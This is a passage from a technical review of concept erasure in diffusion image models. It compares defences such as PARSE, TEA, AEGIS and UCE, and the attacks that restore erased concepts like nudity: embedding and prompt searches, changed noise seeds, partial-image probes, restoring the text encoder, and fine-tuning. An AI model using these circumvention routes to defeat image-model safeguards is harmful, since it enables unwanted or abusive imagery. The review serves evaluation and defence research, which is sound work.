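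PARSE then removes from each erase direction the part it shares with the retained words. Suppose the target's value is (0.8, 0.6) and a retained word's value is (0, 1). Removing the shared part leaves (0.8, 0), so PARSE sets only the first coordinate to zero. The target becomes (0, 0.6), and the retained word does not change. Deleting the target's full direction would have changed the retained word to (−0.48, 0.64), which is how erasing garbage trucks can damage tow trucks.

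PARSE searches for an embedding that restores the erased concept, then deletes that embedding's direction too, provided enough of it lies outside the retained directions. It does this up to five times. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the embedding attack then restored nudity in 3.4% of attempts, down from 84.9%, and garbage trucks in 8.6%, down from 97.1%. Without the repeated search, the attack restored nudity in 24.0% of attempts. FID hardly changed, at 14.24 compared with 14.23 for the original model.

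These are the paper's best combined figures for robustness and quality, but PARSE uses the same kind of search as the embedding attack that tested it. The low success rate of a separate prompt search, 5.4% for nudity, is better evidence that the protection extends beyond attacks that resemble PARSE's own search. Saha and colleagues leave larger models to future work, and PARSE would need redesigning for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 because they have no separate cross-attention layers.

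### TEA and the newer models

Text Encoder Alignment, introduced in *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026), avoids that problem by changing only the text encoder. The method uses 250 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt describes nudity and the other describes a similar scene without it. A small network called a discriminator learns to tell the two kinds apart from their embeddings, while the text encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A second training term keeps the embeddings of the safe prompts close to their original values. The method doesn't search for adversarial prompts, and training on Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes about five seconds, compared with about 15 hours for AdvUnlearn.

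The idea rests on a simple bound. If p_safe is the chance that a safe prompt produces the concept and p_concept the chance for a prompt that asks for it, then

p_concept ≤ p_safe + g

where g is the largest difference, over a suitable set of classifiers, between how often a classifier flags the embeddings of each kind. If safe prompts produce nudity 1% of the time and no classifier separates the two kinds by more than 10 percentage points, prompts that ask for nudity succeed at most 11% of the time. The bound applies to prompts like those in the concept group. An attacker can choose a prompt unlike any of them, so the bound does not guarantee robustness, and only tests can show how far the protection reaches.

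The discriminator processes every word because the text encoder spreads information about the concept across the whole prompt. When Farashah and colleagues aligned only the words that described nudity, the attack success rate on one adversarial prompt set rose from 1.2% to 28.3%.

The next table compares the four methods on nudity. The CLIP scores, multiplied by 100, are for ordinary prompts before and after the edit. Changes within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows because the papers used different prompts and detectors.

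| Method | Model | Kind of test | Success before | Success after | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Prompt search with weights | 100% | 21.1% | 31.1 to 29.0 |
| AEGIS | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Prompt search with weights | 100% | 8.5% | 31.1 to 30.3 |
| AEGIS | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Prompt search with weights | 97.2% | 26.8% | 31.5 to 30.9 |
| PARSE | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Prompt search with weights | 82.2% | 5.4% | 31.4 to 31.3 |
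| TEA | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Ready-made adversarial prompts | 92.6% | 1.1% | 31.5 to 30.7 |
| TEA | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Ready-made adversarial prompts | 42.8% | 7.5% | 32.3 to 31.1 |
| TEA | FLUX.1-dev | Ready-made adversarial prompts | 66.2% | 24.5% | Not given |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA left a success rate of 7.5%, a clear improvement on the roughly 25% left by two other methods that Farashah and colleagues tried. But the test was mild, because the prompts were not found by searching against the defended model, and fewer than half of them worked on the unedited model.

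For FLUX.1-dev, Farashah and colleagues reused the text encoders they had aligned for Stable Diffusion 3.5, without further training. Part of the remaining 24.5% is measurement error, because the detector flagged bare shoulders and midriffs on clothed people as nudity. When a vision-language model classified the same images, the success rate after TEA was 0.3%, 0.8% and 16.5% on the three prompt sets. The rates for the unedited model were also much lower with this classifier, such as 11.5% instead of 67.9% on the first set.

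### Letting language models design the tests

Human testers can miss ways of asking for a concept, and so can a program that uses a single strategy. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, used a group of language-model agents called STACE for this testing. One agent proposes a testing strategy using summaries of published research, and another criticises it. A third writes and runs the code, and the results inform the next round. Each erased model goes through ten rounds of ten images.

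The researchers erased ten concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, with ESD. STACE brought the erased concept back in 51.1% of images on average. The strongest of five other automated tests averaged 48.9%, calculated from its results for each concept, although the paper prints 45.9%. More usefully, STACE's agents restored Mickey Mouse in 20% of images and Superman in 17%, whereas four of the five other tests never exceeded 3% for either character. A developer relying on any of those four would have thought both characters were almost gone. STACE did worse than several simpler tests on dogs and violence, so it can supplement existing tests but not replace them.

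STACE also exposed failures in five other erasure methods. The share of its strategies that worked ranged from 34% against MACE to 68% against SPM, which adds small adapters to the model. On the larger SDXL model with ESD, 32.5% worked. A strategy counts as working if at least one of ten images shows the concept, which is a low bar. If the image judge wrongly flagged 3% of images, about 26% of useless strategies would pass. The tests did not include any of the four defences in the table above.

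### A safe prompt can fail with different noise

Many tests fix the random noise from which each picture starts so that others can repeat the result. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (September 2026) checked whether a prompt that passes such a test stays safe when the noise changes. They ran each of 200 prompts about nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the benchmark's fixed noise and then with 20 other random starts, changing nothing else.

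Prompts that had looked safe with the fixed noise produced nudity in 25% of the new images after UCE, 22% after MACE and 7% after ESD. The rate was 55% for Forget-Me-Not, a method that barely suppressed nudity to begin with. SalUn had the lowest rate, 1%, but the worst image quality.

ESD failed on 14.0% of images with the fixed noise and 12.8% with the 20 random starts, so the fixed noise did not make the average failure rate look lower. It is a mistake, though, to call an individual prompt safe after one image. If every prompt had the same 7% failure rate, a user who generated 20 images would have a 77% chance of at least one failure.

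Komaei Koma and colleagues explain the failures by the way erasure methods train. The concept appears only from some noise starts, so a method that samples starts at random spends much of its short training on cases that are already safe. Their remedy generates images from 20 starts, has a classifier score each for the concept, and trains on the four worst. Each start gets a weight of

w_i = A_i / (Ā + γ)

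where A_i is the classifier's confidence that the concept is present, Ā is the average confidence and γ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With four starts scored 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the weights are about 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0.

Adding this to ESD cut failures from 510 to 201 in 4,000 images. Adding it to ACE, a related method, cut them from 491 to 60. A classifier that was not used in training counted the failures, and human raters largely agreed with it. The effect on image quality varied. ESD's FID improved slightly, from 18.5 to 18.3, while EAP, another erasure method, saw its FID worsen from 16.7 to 17.8. Failures also fell on Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev.

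### What robustness costs

To block more inputs, a method has to change how the model responds to a wider range of meanings, including some harmless ones. TEA has a setting that controls how strongly it protects safe prompts. When Farashah and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 2, the CLIP score improved from 30.3 to 31.0, but the attack success rate on one adversarial prompt set rose from 1.9% to 11.2%. This trade-off varies by method. In tests by Li and colleagues, AEGIS was both more robust than SalUn and much better at generating ordinary images, with an FID of 17.4 compared with 33.6.

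Average scores on ordinary prompts can hide damage to composition, the ability to put the right people, objects and details together in one scene. Komaei Koma and colleagues took prompts about nudity, removed the explicit words and measured how well the images matched the remaining text. The original model's CLIP score was 0.247, compared with 0.244 after MACE, 0.221 after ESD and 0.200 after SalUn. ESD and SalUn had therefore removed part of the harmless scene along with the nudity, although a CLIP score doesn't show whether an object is missing, has the wrong colour or is in the wrong place. Komaei Koma and colleagues cite an earlier paper on this kind of damage by members of their group, *Erasure or Erosion?* (April 2026), as a reason not to strengthen erasure simply by training for longer.

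Erasing a concept sometimes removes the main subject of the image too. Farashah and colleagues erased celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked whether the pictures still contained a face. After erasure with ESD, only 66% to 74% of images did. With one celebrity erased, AdvUnlearn kept a face in 71% of images and TEA in at least 97%. A test that only checks whether the celebrity is recognisable would count an image with no person in it as a success. Saha and colleagues show similar cases, in which models with nudity erased fail to draw a person when prompted for an ordinary photograph of one.

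### Did the attacker know the defence?

A defence can defeat every existing attack and still fall to one designed around its particular weaknesses, and none of the four main defences has clearly passed that kind of test. AdvUnlearn, AEGIS and PARSE were tested against searches that used the defended model's weights. Such searches are much harder to withstand than a fixed set of prompts, but these ones used existing general-purpose programs, and several of AdvUnlearn's designers had helped write the main one used against it. Farashah and colleagues, who state that they introduced no new attack, also ran existing searches with access to the weights. One of these restored erased celebrities in 4% of attempts against TEA on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

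An attacker who knew how these defences work could target their specific weaknesses. AdvUnlearn and TEA leave the denoiser unchanged, so anyone running an open-weight model can restore the original text encoder. PARSE does not delete directions that retained words depend on, so an input built from those words may bring the erased concept back. Nobody has measured how well that would work. Users of a hosted model cannot directly change the text encoder or embeddings, so the results for text prompts are the relevant ones there. Those results cover only text, though, and an attacker may also be able to supply part of an image or alter the denoising process.

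## Does unlearning remove what the model learned, or only hide it?

A model that resists every known adversarial prompt may still contain the erased concept in its weights. Machine unlearning has a stricter standard, which is that the edited model should match one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. This standard is clear when the data are particular images, but much less clear when the target is a concept.

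### The retraining standard

*ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) states the standard for unlearning individual images. The aim is to fine-tune the model, with little compute, so that it behaves as if it had trained only on the remaining images. If someone asks a company to delete ten photographs, the right comparison is clearly a model trained on the same data without those ten.

A request to forget nudity comes with no such list. The developer has to decide whether A_u includes classical paintings, medical diagrams and people in swimwear, and each decision leads to a different retrained model. Even leaving out every listed image may not remove the concept. Friedrich and colleagues trained a model only on images rated safe, and it still produced unsafe pictures, apparently by combining harmless elements. A model could therefore meet the retraining standard exactly and still draw what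 the developer wanted to remove. Developers who use unlearning as a safety measure usually want a model that cannot draw the concept at all, which is a stricter standard.

### Unlearning individual images

The obvious way to forget an image is to continue ordinary training on the remaining ones. This works very slowly, because the training rarely touches the part of the model's behaviour that concerns the forgotten image. ReTrack instead adds noise to the forgotten image a_u and trains the denoiser to turn the result x_t into similar images from the remaining set. It reduces

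Σ w_r ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − (x_t − γ_t a_r)/σ_t‖², with w_r ∝ exp(−‖x_t − γ_t a_r‖² / 2σ_t²)

Here a_r is a remaining image, and γ_t and σ_t are the amounts of picture and noise in the mixture at step t. The fraction is the noise that x_t would contain if it had come from a_r. The weights w_r add up to one and fall steeply with distance. If there are two remaining images, at squared distances of 2σ_t² and 8σ_t² from x_t, their weights are about 95% and 5%. Shi and colleagues prove that the sum over all remaining images is equivalent to ordinary training on them. In practice they use only the ten nearest images and mix in some ordinary training to protect the rest of the model.

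They tested the method on a model trained on 30,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, making it forget ten of them, one at a time. To measure what remained, they added some noise to each forgotten photograph, had the model restore it, and scored how closely the result matched the original.

| Method | Similarity to the forgotten photograph | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.88 | 18.0 |
| Ordinary training on the other photographs | 0.89 | 22.2 |
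| Gradient ascent | 0.14 | 424.6 |
| SISS, which combines the two | 0.50 | 22.0 |
| ReTrack | 0.41 | 21.3 |

Gradient ascent made the model forget the photograph most thoroughly but ruined the model. ReTrack caused more forgetting than SISS and slightly less damage. Two other measures gave similar results on a model trained on handwritten digits and a few pictures of T-shirts. After ReTrack, T-shirts fell from 0.83% of the output to none in 50,000 images, and the T-shirt pictures became much less probable under the model.

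The T-shirt test comes closest to unlearning a concept, because A_u contained every T-shirt and nothing else in the data resembled one. Concepts in a web-trained model are not so cleanly separated. Shi and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 48 pairs of captions and training images, aiming to make the model draw a different picture from the same caption. That result is right for a copied photograph but would be wrong for nudity unless the developer had found and listed every nude photograph, because the nearest neighbours of one are often others.

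The main results also compare ReTrack with the original model, not with a retrained one. A model that had never seen a face could still partly restore it from a noisy copy, because the copy shows much of the face. The score of 0.41 might therefore be higher or lower than true forgetting would give.

### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways a concept-erasure method might work. Guidance-based avoidance changes where the prompt steers the model, but the model may still be able to draw the concept. Destruction-based removal makes images of the concept improbable however the model receives its instructions.

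By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image x given a prompt c is proportional to p(x) · p(c|x), where p(x) is how likely the model is to draw the image at all and p(c|x) is how well the image fits the prompt. Avoidance mainly changes p(c|x), so that pictures of churches no longer fit the word "church", while destruction lowers p(x) for pictures of churches.

Avoidance suppresses the concept, so the model should still generate it when some other input leads to it. Destruction is closer to removal. After it, no kind of input should produce the concept, but the model is also likely to get worse at generating similar concepts. Even then, making a picture improbable is not quite the same as removing everything the model learned about it.

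### Seven methods under four kinds of probe

Lu and colleagues tested seven methods of erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The concepts were ten objects, such as churches, golf balls and garbage trucks, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Warhol. The methods were UCE, the two versions of ESD, gradient ascent, task vectors, RECE and STEREO. RECE repeats UCE-style edits against embeddings that restore the concept, and STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and then trains against them.

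They used four kinds of probe. The first searches for an embedding or a text prompt that restores the concept. The second provides visual context, either a picture with a gap to fill or an image partly generated by the unedited model. The third adds extra random noise during denoising, so that the model can reach images it would not normally produce. The fourth tracks how the output changes as erasure proceeds. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, with accuracy on unrelated concepts in the final column.

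| Method | Concept's name | Embedding search | Prompt search | Extra noise | Image begun for 5 of 50 steps | Image begun for 10 of 50 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 30.7% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 13.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 27.7% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
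| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful when the prompt simply names the concept. An embedding search raises the rate at which the UCE-edited model produces the concept from 4.4% to 71.2%, close to the unedited model's 78% in the tests that started from partly generated images. UCE therefore left the model's ability to draw the concept almost intact. With STEREO, the rate rises only from 0% to 6.3%, but accuracy on unrelated concepts is 52.8%, compared with 75.0% for UCE.

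General damage does not fully explain why the last three methods resist the probes. If gradient ascent had harmed the erased concept only as much as it harmed other concepts, a classifier would still recognise the erased concept about half the time. Under the embedding search, the classifier recognised it 0.6% of the time, so gradient ascent had affected that concept specifically.

A good result on one probe does not predict a good result on another. RECE looks better than task vectors under a prompt search (7.2% against 10.3%) but far worse under an embedding search (58.2% against 6.2%). STEREO withstands both searches, and it still holds when the model is given an image with the first five generation steps done, but with ten steps done the concept returns in 21.2% of images. Task vectors resist partly generated images well, yet the edited model could still fill a gap in Van Gogh's *The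 Starry Night* with a recognisable continuation.

The extra-noise results need a more cautious reading because Lu and colleagues generated 24 images for each prompt and kept the one that best matched the concept. If ESD-u failed independently on 1.0% of images, at least one of 24 would fail 21% of the time, not far below the measured 27.7%. Ordinary samplers that add a normal amount of noise also reached 13% to 21% on the three methods compared. The extra noise thus explains only part of the rise. Still, adding it sometimes revealed what the other probes had missed, including a church that neither search could restore from the same prompt and starting noise.

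In a more qualitative test that traced the concept during erasure, the model tended to settle on one nearby substitute as gradient ascent and task vectors grew stronger. ESD instead produced varied pictures, much like those from an empty prompt. These results fit the two proposed mechanisms, but Lu and colleagues accept that an avoidance method can also produce a consistent substitute. They do not treat the division between the mechanisms as absolute, and STEREO's mixed results support that caution.

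### When the probe supplies the missing content

Some of these probes give the model part of the answer. In the gap-filling test, the gap covered only about 19% of the picture, so the classifier could often recognise the concept from the part the model had not drawn. The classifier recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of images across the seven methods, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. These figures are therefore almost no evidence of what the erased models retained.

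Lu and colleagues therefore also computed a CLIP score for the filled area alone. It fell from 29.5 in the unedited model to 26.9 with UCE and 22.7 with STEREO. This is a better measure, but the surroundings still influence what the model draws in the gap. A model that retained nothing about Van Gogh could still fill a hole in *The Starry Night* by continuing the swirls at its edge.

The test that starts from partly denoised images has the same weakness. Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) used it earlier, in *Unlearning or Concealment?*, on five unlearning methods for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They concluded that the methods mostly separated concepts from their prompts, which they call "concealment". In one test, a model unlearned with ESD-u produced nudity again when the original model had done only about 9% of the denoising. But they also argue formally that an unlearned model can still produce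 the concept when it receives a latent "containing significant information about that concept". If the information is already in the latent, we can't tell from the finished picture how much came from the unlearned model's weights.

The objection weakens the absolute numbers more than the comparison between methods. Every method received partly generated images from the same source, yet after ten steps the concept appeared in 62.1% of images with UCE and only 3.2% with gradient ascent. The UCE-edited model could therefore still complete the concept from a partly generated image, an ability that gradient ascent had disabled.

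Gradient ascent's low score does not prove that the method removed the concept either. The method trains the denoiser to do badly on pictures of the concept, so the denoiser may do worse on them than a model that never saw any. A model trained without church pictures would still have learned walls, windows and towers, and might finish a half-drawn church quite well.

An embedding search has a milder version of the problem, because it uses example pictures of the concept to find the embedding, which then carries some information from them. But the search leaves the weights unchanged, and a single embedding holds far less information than an image. When the embedding brings back a detailed object or style in 71.2% of images, most of the detail probably comes from the model. The embedding results are therefore the best evidence in the study that UCE, ESD-x and RECE suppress concepts without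 removing them.

### Auditing methods that resist prompts

In *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to newer methods. They added noise to a picture of the erased concept and had the edited model restore it with an empty prompt, so that changes to the text pathway could not hide the concept. They argue that many methods fail because they edit too little of the model. The cross-attention weights that process the text make up 2.23% of the denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27% in SDXL.

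Their clearest example of a model that resists adversarial prompts but retains the concept comes from erasing a single object, a golf ball, from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The larger tests on SDXL do not show this, because the older methods erased very little. AdvUnlearn and STEREO were each used to erase ten kinds of object at once, but when prompts named those objects, a classifier still recognised them in 69.3% and 72.2% of images respectively, compared with 87.2% for the unedited model. As expected, a test of the model's internals also found the objects.

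Deng and colleagues' own method, AVCE, also edits the self-attention layers, which do not take the text as input. On SDXL, it reduced recognition by name to 8.2%, and three adversarial prompt attacks succeeded between 14.5% and 17.2% of the time. In the restoration test, a classifier's confidence that the picture still showed the original concept was 0.18, compared with 0.62 for STEREO. With AVCE on FLUX, that confidence was 0.29, so the improvement extends to a newer design.

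These results are encouraging, but Deng and colleagues built AVCE with this kind of audit in mind, so a good score is less informative than it would be for a method designed without it. They also used only one internal audit, and did not fine-tune the edited model or try attacks designed specifically against AVCE.

### Why deeper removal harms related concepts

In the seven-method comparison, the three methods that best resisted the probes also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable when concepts share internal representations. They recorded the denoiser's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for prompts about different concepts. For "horse", 81% of the activations lay close to those of related concepts such as donkeys and foals. The figure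 was 89% for "dog" and 27% for "castle".

Their theorem links this overlap, κ, to the effects of erasure:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the concept, and γ is the average change in activations for prompts about other concepts. L limits how quickly the probability of drawing a concept can change as activations change. With perfect erasure, ε is zero and the minimum change is κ/L. For the same L, the minimum is therefore three times as high for horses as for castles, though the actual change can be larger in either case.

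Their results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 were in the predicted direction. None of 13 methods both blocked the target in more than 90% of images and kept more than 80% of the original accuracy on related concepts. STEREO kept 32% of that accuracy after erasing castles, 15% after erasing horses and 2% after erasing dogs. SEOT, a gentler method, kept 85% on average, but the erased object reappeared in 24.5% of images when the prompt described only its usual surroundings, such as a jockey at a racetrack.

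The proof depends on assumptions that may not hold widely. One is that the shared region makes up at least as large a share of the prompts about other concepts as it does of the target's own region. This is plausible if the other concepts are a few close relatives of the target, but not if they include everything a model can draw. The theorem also bounds changes in activations, which do not necessarily make pictures worse. A model retrained from scratch without horses would have very different activations and could still learn to draw donkeys from photographs of donkeys. The result is therefore a reason for caution about editing an existing model, but it does not show that true removal must damage related concepts. Wang and colleagues tested only objects, so it is unknown how the result applies to styles, real people and sexual content.

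### Breaking the link between a name and its pictures

Another approach defines the goal through information theory. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning*, from March 2026, starts from the idea that a picture should contain no trace of the erased concept y. It measures the trace as

I(x, y) = log p(x|y) − log p(x)

The link between a picture and a name can be measured by how much more likely the picture is when the prompt includes the name, on a log scale. If a picture is eight times as likely when the prompt says "Van Gogh" as it is in general, the value is log 8, or about 2.1, and if the name makes no difference, the value is zero. A diffusion model can estimate this value by predicting the noise in a picture twice, once with the name and once without it, and adding up the squared differences over all noise levels. Researchers can therefore use a frozen copy of the original model to score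 the edited model's pictures.

Optimising that quantity directly would take too much computing power, so the method reduces a simpler error:

‖ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε_θ*(x_t)‖²

The edited model's prediction with the concept's name is trained to match the original model's prediction without it. This is ESD's target with η = 0, although the two methods obtain the noisy images differently. The training changes how the model responds to Van Gogh's name, but it doesn't aim to make the model worse at drawing Van Gogh when something other than his name leads it to do so. Its target is therefore avoidance, in the terms of Lu and colleagues.

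After the new method erased a style or object from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for the UnlearnCanvas benchmark, a classifier still recognised it in about one image in five. The method did better when the researchers erased six artists' styles one after another, and the first style stayed unrecognisable in almost every image throughout. With SalUn, recognition of the first style rose from 16% just after its erasure to 36% after the sixth erasure, which suggests that SalUn had only suppressed the style. Some of the new method's success may reflect wider damage to the model, because its accuracy on the remaining concepts fell from 90.9% to 67.5% over the same sequence.

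Even a perfect score on this measure would not prove that unlearning removed what the model learned. Mutual information here measures how strongly a name is linked to the pictures the model generates from it, while the retraining standard concerns how the training data affected the weights. A model can lose the link between the name and the pictures while its weights retain most of the training data's influence.

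### What would count as proof of removal

Lu and colleagues describe the ideal as a model that no longer generates the concept "under any circumstances". No set of tests could establish that, and even a model that never saw the concept would fall short, because random noise gives every possible picture some tiny probability and a partly finished image given to the model can supply much of the content. A better test is whether a probe recovers more of the concept from the erased model than from a comparison model trained without it.

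After RECE, the concept appeared in 45.4% of images that the original model had begun. This result could be read very differently depending on a missing comparison, which is how often the concept would appear if a model that had never seen it finished the same images. If it appeared in 44% of them, RECE would have removed nearly everything this probe can detect. If it appeared in only 5%, most of the 45.4% would come from content still in the weights.

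Strong evidence of removal would require the erased model and the comparison model to perform alike on several different probes, including some designed after the erasure method to target its weaknesses. Both models should also need about the same amount of further training to learn the concept, since leftover content would help the erased model learn it faster. If the erased model scored well below the comparison model, that would also be a warning, because it would suggest that the method had trained the model to avoid the concept and left a detectable trace.

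Such tests are practical at a small scale. Fan and colleagues retrained a small model without aeroplane images to see what correct forgetting looks like. The paired models of Creţu and colleagues offer a more realistic starting point. Researchers could erase the concept of children from the unfiltered model and compare it with the one trained on filtered data, although images the filter missed would make the result less clear. A cartoon character would make a cleaner first test, because developers can list nearly all of its pictures and agree on what counts as one. Nudity and violence would be much harder to test, because the comparison model would depend on how the developer defined them.

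## What happens when an unlearned model is trained further?

People often fine-tune open-weight models to teach them a new subject or style, and this training can change the same weights that an erasure method edited. Sometimes an erased concept then returns, even though none of the new images show it. This unintended return is called concept resurgence, and researchers can learn from it because the content probably comes from what the model learned before the erasure.

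### Seven erasure methods after harmless fine-tuning

*Unstable Unlearning*, released by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2024 and later revised, measured resurgence for seven erasure methods applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Besides ESD, UCE, MACE and SalUn, it covered SDD and EraseDiff, which retrain the model to ignore the concept's name, and SHS, which, like SalUn, starts by identifying the weights that matter most to the concept.

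They tested each method on four tasks: erasing 100 celebrities, the film character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and a group of unsafe themes (hate, self-harm, violence and harassment). They then fine-tuned the edited models on harmless, related images, such as portraits of other celebrities or other objects. The table shows how often automatic classifiers found the erased content before and after fine-tuning.

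| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 0% → 10% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| SDD | 56% → 97% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 36% | Not tested |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0% → 37% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 32% → 88% |
| SHS | 8% → 89% | 0% → 13% | 40% → 99.9% | 40% → 85% |
| SalUn | 36% → 94% | 0% → 10% | 83% → 91% | 84% → 87% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 10% → 27% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
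| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

Recognition of the erased celebrities rose from 14% to 95% with ESD, close to the 96.5% that Lu, Wang and colleagues had measured for the unedited model. It rose from 4% to 39% with MACE and hardly changed with UCE.

A small rise after fine-tuning is evidence of stability only if the erasure worked in the first place. UCE's share of unsafe images barely changed, from 65% before fine-tuning to 67% after, but it was already high at the start. SalUn's small rise on the three objects is weak evidence for the same reason, because it had barely erased them. UCE's results for celebrities and objects are much better evidence, because the erased concepts were nearly absent both before and after.

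The researchers repeated part of the test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with similar results. After fine-tuning, recognition of erased celebrities rose from 29% to 93% with ESD and from 0.2% to 0.4% with UCE. ESD had suppressed unsafe content far better in this model than in version 1.4, but fine-tuning still raised the rate from 16% to 78%.

Much less training also brought concepts back. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, training for a fiftieth of the usual number of steps raised recognition to 12%. Training for the full number of steps on a fifth of the usual images raised it to 16%. Erasing more concepts at once made resurgence clearly worse for ESD but not for the other six methods.

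### Why UCE held up

UCE's stability is surprising, because Lu, Kriplani and colleagues could easily restore UCE-erased concepts by searching for a suitable embedding. Both results could hold if UCE firmly redirects the concept's name but leaves the model able to draw the concept, and ordinary fine-tuning does not push the model to undo the redirection. A model can therefore pass a test for resurgence and still contain the concept the developer wanted to remove.

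*Unstable Unlearning* conjectures a similar explanation. UCE's formula redirects the concept's name, while MACE handles the name through additional training. UCE also suits concepts that people ask for by name. Violence has no single name to redirect, which may be why UCE erased it poorly.

The fine-tuning method does not explain the difference. UCE showed no resurgence after LoRA fine-tuning, which the researchers used for the other methods, so they retrained all of the UCE model's weights for the main comparison. This harsher test produced only the small increases in the table.

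### Erased concepts under unrelated prompts

Sometimes a fine-tuned model draws an erased object when the prompt asks for something else. For example, a request for an aeroplane produced cars. *Unstable Unlearning* calls this incidental resurgence. The researchers gave each model 2,000 prompts for objects it was supposed to keep, and counted the prompts that produced an erased object after fine-tuning but not before.

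This was rare. The highest average was 0.77%, for SDD with five erased objects, and it varied greatly between runs. MACE reached 0.4%, UCE 0.37% and ESD 0.02%, while SalUn, SHS and EraseDiff had no cases. So the methods that were worst at keeping a concept from returning under its own name were not always the worst here.

Some of these cases may also be due to chance. Pictures of airports often contain cars, and the researchers do not report how often the original model adds a car to a picture of an aeroplane. They count only prompts whose pictures changed for the worse, so ordinary variation between two models would produce some cases. Still, a rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 unwanted pictures in a million, and a prompt filter could not catch them because the prompts are harmless.

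### Overlap between the new images and the erased concept

Portraits of different people have a lot in common, so training on some faces could strengthen parts of the model that also help to draw an erased face. *Unstable Unlearning* studies this idea in a simplified denoiser, which predicts noise by multiplying the unfinished image by a single matrix W. The unfinished image is

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

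where x₀ is a fine-tuning image and ε is random noise. The number α_t is near 0 when the picture is almost all noise and near 1 when it is almost finished. The erased concept corresponds to a set of directions C, and W starts with nothing in those directions, so the erasure is perfect.

Fine-tuning pushes W along another set of directions, S. The analysis measures the overlap between the two sets by γ, which is 0 if some direction in S is at right angles to C and 1 if all of S lies inside C. It then derives a minimum for the part of the fine-tuning gradient that points into the erased directions:

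‖gradient in C‖ ≥ 2√(1 − α_t) · √γ

A second result concerns how far the weights move in response. The training loss is shaped like a bowl, and where the bowl is nearly flat, a small slope leads to a long step before the loss stops falling. The best step within C has a size of at least

‖gradient in C‖ / [2(α_t λ + 1 − α_t)]

where λ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning images along the erased directions. Suppose γ = 0.04 and α_t = 0.9, so that the gradient in C is at least 0.126. If λ = 4, the step is at least 0.017. If λ = 0.1, it is at least 0.33, about 20 times as large. Erased directions in which the new images hardly vary are therefore the most sensitive to a small push.

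The bounds do not quite prove the researchers' conclusion that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable. Because γ measures how much S overlaps with C in the direction of least overlap, a single direction in S at right angles to C makes γ zero, even if all the others overlap heavily. The gradients of a large and varied set of images almost certainly include such a direction, in which case the bounds do not guarantee any resurgence.

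Further training can also change the erased directions without bringing the concept back. If the new images contain nothing along one of those directions, this simplified denoiser eventually learns to remove everything there as noise, which is the opposite of resurgence. The analysis makes overlap a plausible cause of resurgence but does not show how large its effect is in a real image generator. The researchers leave open whether their results extend beyond linear models.

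### Training on increasingly distant subjects

If overlap is the cause, training on images close to the erased concept should revive it fastest. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten related subjects in turn, at increasing distance from the erased one. When the erased concept was golf balls, the subjects ranged from golf clubs and tees to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They generated the training images with Stable Diffusion 3 and used a classifier to discard any that showed the erased concept.

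Their main measure of stability is the revival point, the number of subjects after which the concept is restored. The concept counts as restored when a classifier recognises it in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score is within 0.02 of the original model's. For a second measure, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the erased model on each subject and recorded how much training it took to restore the CLIP score.

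| Erased concept | Method | Recognised before | Recognised after ten subjects | Revival point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | ESD-u | 0% | 54% | 4 |
| Golf ball | SalUn | 0% | 46% | 3 |
| Golf ball | MACE | 0% | 15% | None |
| Golf ball | UCE | 1% | 11% | None |
| Van Gogh's style | ESD-u | 8% | 44% | 5 |
| Van Gogh's style | SalUn | 15% | 70% | 1 |
| Nudity | ESD | 24% | 73% | 2 |
| Nudity | MACE | 16% | 70% | None |
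| Nudity | Receler | 0% | 61% | None |

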